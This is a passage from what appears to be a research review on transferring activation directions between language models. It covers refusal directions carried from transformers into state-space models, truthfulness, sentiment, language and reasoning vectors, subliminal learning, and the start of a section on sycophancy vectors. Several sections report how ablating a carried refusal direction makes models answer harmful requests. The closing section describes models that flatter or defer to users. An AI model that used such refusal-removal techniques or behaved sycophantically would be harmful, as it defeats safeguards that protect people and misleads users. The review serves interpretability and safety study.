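where x(t) is the layer's input at token t, h(t) is the state and y(t) is the output. Training fixes A and D, while B, C and the step size Δ depend on the current input. The step size controls how quickly the old content of the state fades and how strongly the new token enters it.

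The layer then adds its output to a residual stream, so researchers can look for directions there just as they do in Llama.

Bosco and Srinivasan take Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction from the layer's output, just before the layer adds it to the residual stream. On harmful and harmless prompts matched for wording, a probe on that output reaches an AUROC of 0.99, while a probe that uses only surface features gets 0.54. A probe on the step size reaches 0.95, so the step size also carries information about harm. But refusal doesn't depend on that information. When they froze the step size at its average, Falcon-Mamba refused 23 of 24 test prompts, compared with 22 before.

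They argue that researchers must read the direction from layer outputs rather than the accumulated stream. In Falcon-Mamba, steering with a direction computed from layer outputs produced refusals whether they added it to the outputs or to the stream. A direction computed from the stream produced repetitive text at the same strength. This control is useful because it separates the effect of where the vector is computed from the effect of where it is added. At much lower strengths, however, stream directions also produced coherent refusals in Falcon-Mamba and Llama 3.1, and Arditi and colleagues computed all their vectors from the stream. The choice of site seems to affect the maximum usable steering strength more than whether a usable direction exists.

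### Why the type of map matters

To align two models A and B, Bosco and Srinivasan ran both on the same harmful and harmless prompts and fitted maps to the paired activations. Their flexible map is a matrix W chosen to minimize

sum of ‖Wa − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

where a and b are the two models' activations on one prompt, and λ penalizes large entries in W.

Suppose the fit is good, so that Wa is close to b for every prompt. Then W also sends the average of A's harmful activations close to the average of B's, and does the same for the harmless ones. Subtracting the two averages gives

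W r(A) ≈ r(B)

where r is each model's difference-in-means vector. The carried vector is then simply B's own vector, and ablating it repeats the native experiment under another name. The models need not resemble each other for this to happen, least of all when there are fewer prompts than dimensions.

Bosco and Srinivasan's measurements confirm this worry. When they sent random directions from A through W, some came out with a cosine as high as 0.515 with B's refusal direction, so W strongly tended to move inputs toward that direction regardless of what they were.

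A rotation preserves every length and angle, so it can't adjust to each prompt separately. If two prompts have perpendicular activations in A and nearly parallel ones in B, no rotation can match both. A close fit over many prompts is therefore evidence that their activations are arranged similarly in A and B, which makes rotation the stricter test.

Bosco and Srinivasan go further and say that a rotation has no freedom to construct the target's direction. That is too strong. Imagine two models that agree on nothing except that each puts harmful prompts on one side and harmless prompts on the other. Center the activations, and the harmful prompts average r/2 and the harmless ones −r/2 in each model. The best rotation depends on the sum of baᵀ over all prompts. A harmful prompt contributes about r(B)r(A)ᵀ/4, and so does a harmless one, because the two minus signs cancel. If the other differences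 between prompts are unrelated in the two models, their contributions tend to average out, and for n prompts the sum is roughly

(n/4) r(B) r(A)ᵀ

The rotation that best fits this sum turns r(A) to point along r(B). Two models' refusal directions could therefore match almost perfectly after rotation even if the rest of their activations had nothing in common. Bosco and Srinivasan report a cosine of 0.998 between the rotated direction and Falcon-Mamba's own. Because their fitting data included harmful and harmless prompts, that figure could reflect either a shared geometry or only a shared contrast between the two kinds of prompt.

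Before fitting the rotation, they rescale each coordinate of each model by its typical spread. This stretches the coordinates by different amounts, so the rotation relates the rescaled activations, not the ones the models compute with. When they skipped the rescaling, the directions carried over from Llama and Mistral had cosines of only 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, and ablating them barely changed its behavior. They explain that a few coordinates with large values otherwise dominate the fit, which is plausible given the outlier coordinates that Elhage and colleagues studied.

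### Ablation through the flexible map

The first ablation results use the flexible map to carry the refusal direction both ways between a transformer and a state-space model. Mistral 7B is a transformer from a different developer than Llama's, and Falcon3-Mamba is a second state-space model, trained independently of Falcon-Mamba. Each figure is the share of harmful requests that the model answered, where a request counts as answered if Llama Guard 3 judged the reply unsafe.

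| Direction carried from → to | No ablation | Native direction | Carried direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama → Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
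| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

In all six rows the carried direction has a far larger effect than the random one, but the random control is weaker than it looks. Because W pulls random directions toward the target's refusal direction, Bosco and Srinivasan removed that component from each random vector after mapping it. The control therefore shows that a direction with no refusal component does little, but it doesn't rule out that other directions from A would also have worked after passing through W. For Falcon-Mamba to Mistral, they mention that an earlier control without this correction had made the effect look unspecific.

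The judge is fairly reliable. It agreed with the consensus of two human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies. All its errors were safe replies labeled unsafe, which would inflate every column of the table somewhat.

Steering is a second test, and its result also depends on the direction's sign. Bosco and Srinivasan added the carried direction to Falcon-Mamba while it responded to harmful requests worded to get around refusal. The share it answered fell from 97.0% to 28.5% with Llama's direction and to 29.5% with Mistral's, and the random control had no such effect. Steering the transformers with directions from the state-space models did little to make them refuse. The evidence that a carried direction is sufficient for refusal therefore comes only from transfers into Falcon-Mamba.

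### When the carried direction beats the native one

Llama answered 50.5% of the harmful requests when its own refusal direction was ablated, and 79.0% when the direction mapped from Falcon-Mamba was ablated instead. If the map had reproduced Llama's own direction, the two numbers should have been about equal.

The judge sometimes counts incoherent replies as unsafe, which could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. In the pairs where the carried direction did better, 77% to 100% of its replies passed a coherence check, compared with 93% to 100% for the native direction. Even if Llama's rate was the lowest, 77%, and the judge counted every incoherent reply as unsafe, 56% of Llama's replies would still have been both coherent and unsafe.

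The ablation may also have been too strong for a transformer. When Bosco and Srinivasan used the rotation map to carry Falcon-Mamba's direction into Mistral, at a strength suited to Falcon-Mamba, the judge counted 92.5% of requests as answered, but only 3.0% of the replies were coherent. They rightly exclude that result. A milder version of this problem could have affected Llama, where even the random direction raised the share of requests counted as answered from 2.5% to 8.0%, the largest rise for a random direction in the table.

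A third possibility is that the carried direction really is better than the native difference-in-means vector, as Wollschläger and colleagues' optimized vectors were. The map W carries over only what can be predicted about Llama from Falcon-Mamba's activations, so it might filter out some of what is peculiar to Llama's average and leave a cleaner refusal direction. This would fit the table, where the carried direction beats the native one in all three rows that end in a transformer and loses in all three that end in a state-space model. But nobody has tested this explanation, and the pattern could equally come from differences in how well the ablation strength suits each model.

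A refusal direction carried over from another model can have a larger effect than the target model's native direction. A larger effect doesn't necessarily mean it matches the native direction more closely.

### Rotation into three kinds of model

The rotation results cover targets that are not ordinary transformers. RWKV-6 is a recurrent network that carries information forward in a state, like Falcon-Mamba, but updates that state by a different rule. Zamba2 combines state-space layers with occasional attention layers. Its width is 3,584, compared with 4,096 for the other models, so the map into it has to drop some dimensions.

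| Direction carried from → to | No ablation | Carried direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| Llama → RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama → Zamba2, state-space layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama → Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Falcon-Mamba gives the cleanest result. The carried and native directions have almost the same effect (44.0% and 41.5%, a difference of five requests with 200 per condition), the random direction has no effect, and all the replies were coherent.

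In RWKV-6, adding a random direction makes the model answer about a third of the requests, so more than half of the increase from 3.0% to 54.7% may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The remaining difference between the transferred and random directions is still well outside the margin of error over 300 requests, but its size depends on how answers are counted. A simple search for refusal phrases put the rates at 28.3% for the transferred direction and 0.7% for the random one. RWKV-6 often began with an apology and then either complied or fell into repetition, and the search counted these replies as refusals. The judge read the whole reply, so the smaller difference it found is the better estimate.

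In Zamba2, nearly all of the effect comes from the state-space layers. At the attention layers, the carried direction raised the share only from 8.9% to 16.7%, which Bosco and Srinivasan don't treat as decisive. RWKV-6 and Zamba2 each had only one safety-trained release to test, so neither result has been replicated in a second model of its kind.

### Do these results show a shared representation?

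Bosco and Srinivasan give two more arguments that the match does not come only from the contrast they introduced. In the first, a control, they fitted the rotation after pairing one model's activation for each prompt with the other model's activation for a different prompt. A harm probe carried into Falcon-Mamba through this rotation had an AUROC of 0.33, worse than guessing, compared with 1.00 through the correctly fitted rotation.

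This shows that rotations don't succeed automatically and that the pairing matters. But mismatching the prompts can break both the pairing of individual prompts and the pairing of classes across the models (harmful with harmful, harmless with harmless), and the derivation above depends only on the pairing of classes. If harmful prompts had stayed paired with other harmful prompts, the fitted rotation should still have turned one model's contrast onto the other's, and the probe should have kept working. The collapse to 0.33 therefore suggests that the shuffling mixed the two classes. A more informative control would shuffle prompts within each class and measure how much of the transfer survives.

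The second argument comes from held-out categories. XSTest is a collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound similar, divided into eight categories such as privacy, discrimination and figurative language. Bosco and Srinivasan left out one category at a time and fitted Falcon-Mamba's own probe, the transformer's probe and the rotation on the other seven. They then tested both probes on the missing category.

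The native and carried probes both averaged 0.95 over the eight categories, whether the carried one came from Llama or Mistral. Discrimination was the hardest category, with scores of 0.78 for the native probe and 0.75 for the carried one. The two probes' scores correlated at 0.99 across categories. Excluding the discrimination category, the correlation was 0.85 for the probe from Llama and still 0.99 for the one from Mistral. The carried probe beat its mismatched control in all 16 tests. On BeaverTails, a second collection with 14 categories of harm, the probe carried from Llama scored 1.00, compared with 0.51 for the control.

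The test rules out a map that works only for the prompts or kinds of harm used to fit it. Bosco and Srinivasan believe it also rules out a map that only recovers Falcon-Mamba's own direction. They reason that such a map couldn't reproduce which categories are hard for Falcon-Mamba.

That inference seems backwards. If the rotation had turned Llama's probe into an exact replica of Falcon-Mamba's own probe, the two would give every prompt the same score and so have the same AUROC in every category, including the hard ones. The close tracking is therefore what we'd expect if the map had recovered the native direction. It could well have done so, because the other seven categories still contained both harmful and harmless prompts.

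Bosco and Srinivasan give better evidence in a less prominent experiment, which compared two ways of using between 4 and 64 labeled prompts in the target model. The first computed a direction from those prompts. The second used them to fit a map between the models, then carried over a direction computed from many more labels in the source model. On a category of harm that neither method had seen, the carried direction did better at every number of prompts, by 0.032 to 0.046 in AUROC. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 74.2% of harmful prompts, while the direct one caught 62.8%.

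The map outperformed the direct method only when the test prompts came from different harm categories than the labeled ones. If it had only reconstructed the direction available from those few target prompts, it should have done no better. The source model must therefore have contributed information about other kinds of harm, in a form that carried over to the target's activations. This supports some sharing between the models beyond the bare contrast.

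The representation that the models share may be closer to harmfulness than to refusal. The probes were trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and Zhao and colleagues' work suggests that models encode harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. For example, a probe on Codestral-Mamba, a state-space model for writing code, detects harm with an AUROC of 1.00, yet the model rarely refuses anything, and Bosco and Srinivasan could not make it refuse at any strength of steering along its own direction that they tried. A probe could transfer perfectly to such a model even if the model never refused. The ablation and steering results are therefore much better evidence about refusal than the probe scores.

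### Maps that never saw the refusal contrast

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, avoided the main objection to Bosco and Srinivasan's design by fitting their maps on prompts chosen for some other purpose. They used seven chat models with one to eight billion parameters (three from the Llama family, three from Qwen 2.5 and one from Gemma 2). They fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs of models on LIMA, a collection of about a thousand varied instructions, without using labels for harm or refusal. The refusal vectors came from a separate set of prompts, and the harmful requests for the final test came from three other sets.

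Their method, MATCHA, also drops the assumption that each layer in one model has a single counterpart in the other. Earlier methods often pair layers at the same relative depth, so that layer 16 of 32 goes with layer 14 of 28. MATCHA builds each target layer from a mixture of all the source layers:

mixture for target layer ℓ = sum over source layers j of α(ℓ, j) x(j)

Here x(j) is the source model's activation at layer j, and the weights α(ℓ, j) sum to 1 for each target layer ℓ. A small attention mechanism computes the weights from the source activations, so the weights can change with the prompt. A linear projection shared by all layers then maps the mixture into the target model's space, and a small nonlinear network adjusts the result.

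The weights mostly follow depth, but each target layer uses a band of neighboring source layers. Restricting each target layer to its single best source layer made the match worse on every retrieval measure. On new prompts, the target activation closest to a mapped activation came from the same prompt 81% to 85% of the time, depending on the models' relative sizes, compared with 69% to 76% when layers were paired by relative depth. The gains were largest between models from different families. Mapping a refusal direction to the layer at the same relative depth could therefore miss the best layer in the other model.

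To transfer refusal, Sudakov and colleagues map the activations of the model they want to steer into the space of the model that has the refusal vector. They apply the vector there and map the resulting change back. On average across the 42 pairs, models answered harmful requests more often when steered through MATCHA than through the other alignment methods in the main comparison, and this held on all three test sets. A probe for wrong answers to trivia questions also transferred, but only modestly, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.69.

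The fitting prompts were not selected for harm, so the maps had little chance to learn the refusal contrast directly. They had to place refusal correctly based on how the two models relate on ordinary requests. In this respect the experiment is better evidence of a transferable direction than Bosco and Srinivasan's. It is weaker in other respects, because all seven models are transformers and the maps are nonlinear and adapt to the prompt, so they have far more freedom than a rotation. Success through such a map shows that one model's vector can be used in another, but it is much weaker evidence that the two spaces have the same shape.

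The steering may not depend on the layer correspondences, either. In one of the pair-by-pair tables of steering results, an ordinary neural network that maps all the layers at once, with no explicit layer map, did best in 15 of the 42 pairs, and MATCHA did best in 9. The ordinary network was much worse at reconstructing activations, so more accurate reconstruction evidently does not guarantee more effective steering.

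Sudakov and colleagues chose the strength and sign of the intervention for each pair by finding the setting that made the model answer the largest number of harmful requests in validation. In six of the 42 pairs, all involving Qwen 2.5 1.5B or 3B, the chosen setting for MATCHA strengthened the refusal direction instead of suppressing it. The map may have flipped the direction, or any strong push may have disturbed the model enough to stop some refusals, as a random direction did in RWKV-6. The main comparison includes unsteered models and native vectors but no matched random control, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. A rotation fitted on general prompts and tested against random directions would combine the strengths of the two studies. Researchers have already used maps fitted on neutral text to carry truthfulness and sentiment directions between models.

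## Truthfulness and sentiment directions carried between three model families

Sadeghi and Becker carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted their maps on neutral text, so the maps couldn't learn either contrast directly, whereas Bosco and Srinivasan's maps could learn refusal directly. Sadeghi and Becker used each carried direction both as a probe and as a steering vector. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' above-chance performance, while the carried steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the native vectors' effect.

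None of these experiments involved refusal, sycophancy or a persona such as evil, and neither did other groups' transfers of language and reasoning vectors between models. A study of subliminal learning used vectors for emotions and for loving particular animals, which are closer to personas, but it did not transfer any vectors between models.

### From the best probe to the difference-in-means

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole series of directions between the best probe and the difference-in-means vector r:

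w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ r, scaled to length 1

I is the identity matrix and Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how much examples of the same class vary along each direction. When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and w(λ) points along r. As λ shrinks, w(λ) gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot. They give λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because τ is about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma.

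Suppose activations have two entries. True and false answers differ by 2 on average in the first entry and by 1 in the second, and within each class the standard deviations are 4 and 0.5. Then r = (2, 1). If both classes are normally distributed, r has an AUROC of 0.67, because the noisy first entry dominates its score. With λ = 0, we divide each entry of r by its variance and get (0.125, 4). This direction relies almost entirely on the second entry and has an AUROC of 0.93.

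But this probe has a cosine of only 0.47 with r, so pushing the activation along the probe moves it less than half as far along r as an equal push along r itself. If the model's behavior depends mainly on the component along r, the best probe will be a weak steering vector.

### A fixed budget for side effects

One direction can also appear to steer better than another simply because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker ran 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences through each model with and without steering, and computed

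K = average over sentences of the sum over tokens v of p₀(v) log(p₀(v) / p₁(v))

where p₀(v) and p₁(v) are the probabilities of v as the next token without and with steering. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero if steering doesn't change the predictions. They compared all directions at the same K, which they set to the side effect of r when the push is 10% as long as the activation (1% in Gemma). The budget is a fair way to compare directions, though it only controls disturbance on neutral text. A direction could stay within it and still disrupt answers to the test questions.

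For truthfulness, the researchers measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer to a TruthfulQA question relative to the most likely false answer. For sentiment, they took the first 24 words of a Yelp review, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering changed the odds of a positive word coming next. A vector can score well on either measure without changing what the model would write.

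In all three models and for both concepts, probing worked best near λ = τ, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at r. Steering worked best much closer to r, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. On truthfulness, the direction at τ had 21% to 64% of r's steering effect. On sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as r, but the probe used up to 120 words of each review while the steering prompts contained 24. When both used the same short text, the direction at τ had 22% to 54% of r's steering effect on sentiment.

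The explanation in terms of r fits these results well. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's steering effect from its cosine with r and the strength the budget allowed. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in all six cases, though they were too low in Gemma. Gemma's r is an extreme case of the two-entry example. Steering along it works even though it barely detects either concept, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63.

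### Two rules for carrying a direction

To carry directions from a model A to a model B, they fitted a linear map M with an offset c, so that B's activation on a text is approximately Ma + c, where a is A's activation on the same text. They fitted M on 12,800 Wikipedia sentences and half-sentences, and fitted a separate map N, with its own offset, from B back to A. N is not the inverse of M, which has no inverse when the models have different widths.

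A steering vector r is a displacement, so the forward map turns it into Mr. A probe w has to score B's activations, so it becomes Nᵀw. The offsets cancel in the displacement and add the same constant to every probe score, which doesn't affect the AUROC.

The two rules differ when the map stretches the space. Suppose A and B are identical except that B's second entry is ten times as large. The steering vector (1, 1) in A becomes (1, 10) in B, because the same change in the second entry is ten times as large in B. The probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1), which offsets B's larger second entry and keeps the score the same. Applying the steering rule to the probe would give (1, 10), which weights the second entry a hundred times too heavily.

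This mistake has large effects. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma with the steering rule, the probes had between −10% and 17% of the native probe's performance above chance, compared with 86% to 91% with the correct rule. Steering vectors carried from Gemma into Llama and Qwen had 62% to 81% of the native effect with the steering rule, but between −13% and 7% with the probe rule.

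### Transfer results

The table gives each carried direction's performance as a fraction of the native direction's. For probes, the fraction is calculated after subtracting 0.5 from each AUROC. Qwen's own truthfulness probe has an AUROC of 0.96, so the 0.81 for the probe from Llama corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87. "Unknown" is a direction for questions that a model can't answer correctly.

| Carried from → to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering | Unknown: probe | Unknown: steering |
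|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

For truthfulness and sentiment, the probe lost less in transfer than the steering vector in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was sentiment from Llama to Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the directions used to read a concept are more similar across these models than the directions used to change it.

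They had decided in advance to count a ratio of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and a ratio below 0.5 as weak sharing. By that rule, nine of the twelve cases are inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio lies between the two thresholds. Truthfulness from Llama to Gemma is the only case that combines a strong probe with weak steering, and the two sentiment transfers into Qwen are strong for both probing and steering. The thresholds are round numbers, though, and a steering ratio of 0.6 still shows that the vector partly transferred.

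A more serious problem is that AUROC can't rise above 1, so it understates how much a good probe loses. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 loses a third of the separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations, its AUROC falls only to about 0.90. The carried probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation. By this measure, they still beat the steering vectors in all six truthfulness cases but in only three of the six sentiment cases, so I would not read much into the sentiment gap.

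The loss in steering could also come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. For truthfulness, however, the two maps into Gemma had the best fit and the lowest steering ratios. This is only weak evidence that the maps are not the cause, because a map could predict most of an activation well and still misplace the small part that affects truthfulness.

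A rotation fitted on the same neutral text carried the probes about as well as the flexible maps in ten of the twelve cases, keeping 80% to 95%. The exceptions were the sentiment probes carried into Gemma, which kept 57% from Llama and 76% from Qwen. A rotation can't stretch the space, and this one wasn't fitted on true and false answers, so the result is good evidence that the models arrange truthfulness similarly relative to ordinary text. But Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer with the rotation, so the evidence only covers detection.

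### A carried vector can work while pointing away from the native one

The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had 72% and 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector, in the right direction, although their cosines with it were −0.17 and −0.02. Vectors can have similar effects despite a negative cosine if they differ mainly in entries that don't affect sentiment. For example, if only the first entry affects sentiment, (1, 5) and (1, −1) both make the model more positive, although their cosine is −0.55.

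Something like this probably happens in Gemma, where most of the native vector's length seems to lie along directions unrelated to sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions from further along the series toward the probe and found positive cosine similarities between carried and native directions, up to 0.50 from Llama and 0.64 from Qwen.

High cosines can also mislead. In the other ten cases, the carried and native vectors had cosines of 0.53 to 0.81. The chance baseline was a meaningless difference-in-means vector, computed from shuffled labels in the source model and then carried over. The 95th percentile of its cosine with the native vector ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 across the pairs and concepts, far above the 0.014 expected for random directions in 5,120 dimensions. A cosine of 0.6 therefore isn't necessarily impressive.

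### Steering toward "I don't know"

For the "unknown" direction, Sadeghi and Becker used 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed the models to say that they didn't know. They collected six answers per question from each model, then contrasted the questions it never answered correctly with those it answered correctly at least once. Since the models declined most questions, the direction largely separates questions that a model will decline from those it will answer correctly.

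The researchers then steered each model on questions where it had given a wrong answer that it seldom repeated. When steered with their own vectors, Llama declined another 44% of these questions, Qwen another 30% and Gemma another 18%. Vectors carried over from other models produced 30% to 79% of those increases.

These ratios probably overstate the transfer, because a random direction with the same side effect also raised the rate by 7 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. Llama's vector raised Qwen's rate by 12 points, only 3 more than the random direction did. Subtracting the random effect from both the carried and the native gains gives ratios of 14% to 71%.

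The probes did much better, keeping 89% to 96% of the native performance above chance. Their AUROCs were further from the ceiling than in the other experiments, and they kept 82% to 92% even when measured by separation. The gap between the two roles is clearest here. The result is also somewhat surprising, because the labels came from each model's own answers, and the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer.

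Declining a question for lack of knowledge is closer to refusal than truthfulness or sentiment is. But Joad and colleagues found that ablating a safety-based refusal direction in Gemma 2 left many such non-safety refusals in place, so a direction for refusing harmful requests may not transfer at the same rate.

The gap may arise because a carried probe can work if the map preserves anything correlated with the label, whereas a carried steering vector has to change the activations in a way that the target's later layers use. The experiments don't isolate this cause, however, and three models are too few to show how general the gap is.

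### Language vectors between two sizes of Gemma

Other groups have mostly carried steering vectors between models without comparing them with probes. Sadeghi and Becker cite 2025 work by Bello and colleagues and by Oozeer and colleagues, who used affine maps and autoencoders to carry steering vectors between model sizes and across families.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carried vectors between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Model stitching connects a layer of one model to a layer of another through a learned map. They trained maps M and N in opposite directions together, on web text, to minimize (leaving out the offsets)

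‖Ma − b‖² + ‖Nb − a‖² + ‖NMa − a‖² + ‖MNb − b‖²

where a and b are the two models' activations. The last two terms encourage the maps to undo each other, and Chen and colleagues found that this made the maps more accurate.

They steered the models to answer English prompts in one of twenty other European languages. Each steering vector was the mean activation on text in the target language minus the mean on English text. The table shows the share of responses in the target language for seven of these languages. Without steering, that share was never above 1%.

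| Language | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% | 69% | 60% |

The German vector transferred almost perfectly, while the Greek and Czech vectors lost nearly all their effect when mapped to the larger 9B model. That model's native Greek and Czech vectors worked, so it does have usable directions for these languages, but the map apparently did not recover them.

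The likely reason is that the web text used for fitting contains little Greek or Czech. Chen and colleagues found that vectors for more common languages generally transferred better. Fitting can't determine how to map a feature that hardly ever varies in the data. Bosco and Srinivasan's refusal experiments had the opposite problem, because their fitting data varied along exactly the contrast they wanted to test. A successful transfer through a map fitted on neutral text is therefore more informative than a failed one.

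For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the 9B model's own vectors barely worked, but those from the 2B model did. These results, like those for the refusal vector carried from Falcon-Mamba into Llama, show that a model's native difference-in-means vector isn't always the most effective one for that model. The ratio of carried to native effect can therefore be high because the native vector is poor.

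Chen and colleagues also tried vectors for following formatting instructions, using the chat versions of both models, but these transferred less well. They suggest this is because the vectors came from the end of prompts in the chat template, while they had fitted the map on ordinary web text without special tokens. Refusal vectors could have the same problem, since Arditi and colleagues took theirs from template tokens. A map for refusal vectors should therefore probably be fitted on neutral prompts in the chat template.

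A probe transferred from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. The steering experiments used different models, so we can't tell from this study whether probes transfer better than steering vectors.

### Reasoning vectors swapped without a map

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) copied vectors between variants of the same model without using a map. They trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning to make the model solve more mathematics problems, while keeping its weights fixed. In the math version of Qwen 2.5 7B, training these vectors raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, almost as much as training all the weights.

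They then put each variant's vectors into the other variants. The table shows the resulting gain in accuracy as a fraction of the gain from the recipient's own vectors.

| Model | Base → instruct | Instruct → base | Base → math | Math → base | Instruct → math | Math → instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.05 | −0.34 |
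| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 | – | – | – | – |

Most of the copied vectors helped, which Sinii and colleagues take as a sign that further training largely preserves the relevant directions. But variants of one model are hardly independent, and even among them the results range from nearly full transfer to a loss of accuracy. Vectors trained on a base model always worked better in its instruct version than vectors trained on the instruct version worked in the base model.

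It is also unclear whether the transferred vectors are directions for reasoning. In the math version of Qwen, a vector trained for the last layer only mainly made replies begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from that vector. The transferred sets include vectors for every layer, so they can do more than this, but part of their effect could still be a preference for certain opening words. Such a preference would transfer easily between variants of one model because they share a vocabulary.

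### Trait vectors with effects specific to one model

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on text the teacher wrote that is unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher instructed "You love cats" writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers starts naming cats as its favorite animal. This works mainly when the student and teacher start from the same model.

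Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain this with steering vectors in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They computed a trait vector by subtracting the mean activation under a neutral instruction from the mean under the trait instruction, much as other researchers compute persona vectors. Students hardly picked up the trait when the researchers ablated this vector in the teacher as it wrote the numbers, but they did when the researchers steered the teacher with the vector instead of giving it the instruction. Training on the numbers had moved the students' activations in a direction similar to the trait vector.

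Their explanation is that a trait vector has two kinds of effect. The first, such as making the model talk about cats, would be similar in any model. The second is a slight change in unrelated output, such as which numbers the model tends to produce, and it depends on the individual model. A student that starts from the same model can learn the vector from these slight changes, but a different model would learn nothing from them.

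To test this, Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for four animals and six emotions separately in Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B. They steered each model with its own vector and measured how much better it predicted text that either model had written while showing the trait. The improvement is (L₀ − L₁) / L₀, where L₀ is the average prediction error per token without steering and L₁ is the average with steering.

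Steering reliably helped a model predict its own text. It helped less with the other model's text, and steering OLMo made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. This supports the idea that some effects are model-specific. But steering OLMo also didn't help it predict Qwen's text about the traits themselves, where the shared effect should have appeared. Either the vectors have less in common than this explanation requires, or prediction error isn't sensitive enough to detect what they share.

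Results differed for two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one trained for chat and the other for extended reasoning. Steering either version improved its predictions of both versions' text, including the numbers, so the effects specific to OLMo persisted despite the differences in later training.

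## Sycophancy: one direction or several

A sycophantic model might endorse a user's false claim, side with the user's politics, drop a correct answer when the user objects, or call the user brilliant. Researchers have computed "sycophancy vectors" from several of these behaviors, and the vectors often point in different directions. The evidence so far favors several directions over one. One group looked for a separate praise direction in five models and found it in all of them. But a vector meant to reduce sycophantic agreement in Llama 3 8B also made the model less willing to agree with users who were right.

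### How to build a sycophancy vector

Sycophancy steering largely goes back to Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a paired version of difference-in-means. The researchers took two-option questions in which one option matches the user's view. They ran the model on each question twice, once followed by the letter of the matching option and once by the other letter, and averaged the difference at the letter:

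v = mean over questions of [x(question, sycophantic letter) − x(question, other letter)]

The two prompts in a pair differ in a single token, the answer letter, so subtracting their activations mostly removes the topic of the question. The effect of the letter averages out only if the sycophantic option is A about as often as B. This balance matters because activations always separate by letter, as Panickssery and colleagues note, but separate by behavior only from about a third of the way through the network.

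The sycophancy questions came from two existing collections, one on politics and one on views about language-processing research. The vector therefore represents the difference between agreeing and disagreeing with the user, and can't be used to tell whether a model is deferring to the user or happens to hold the same opinion.

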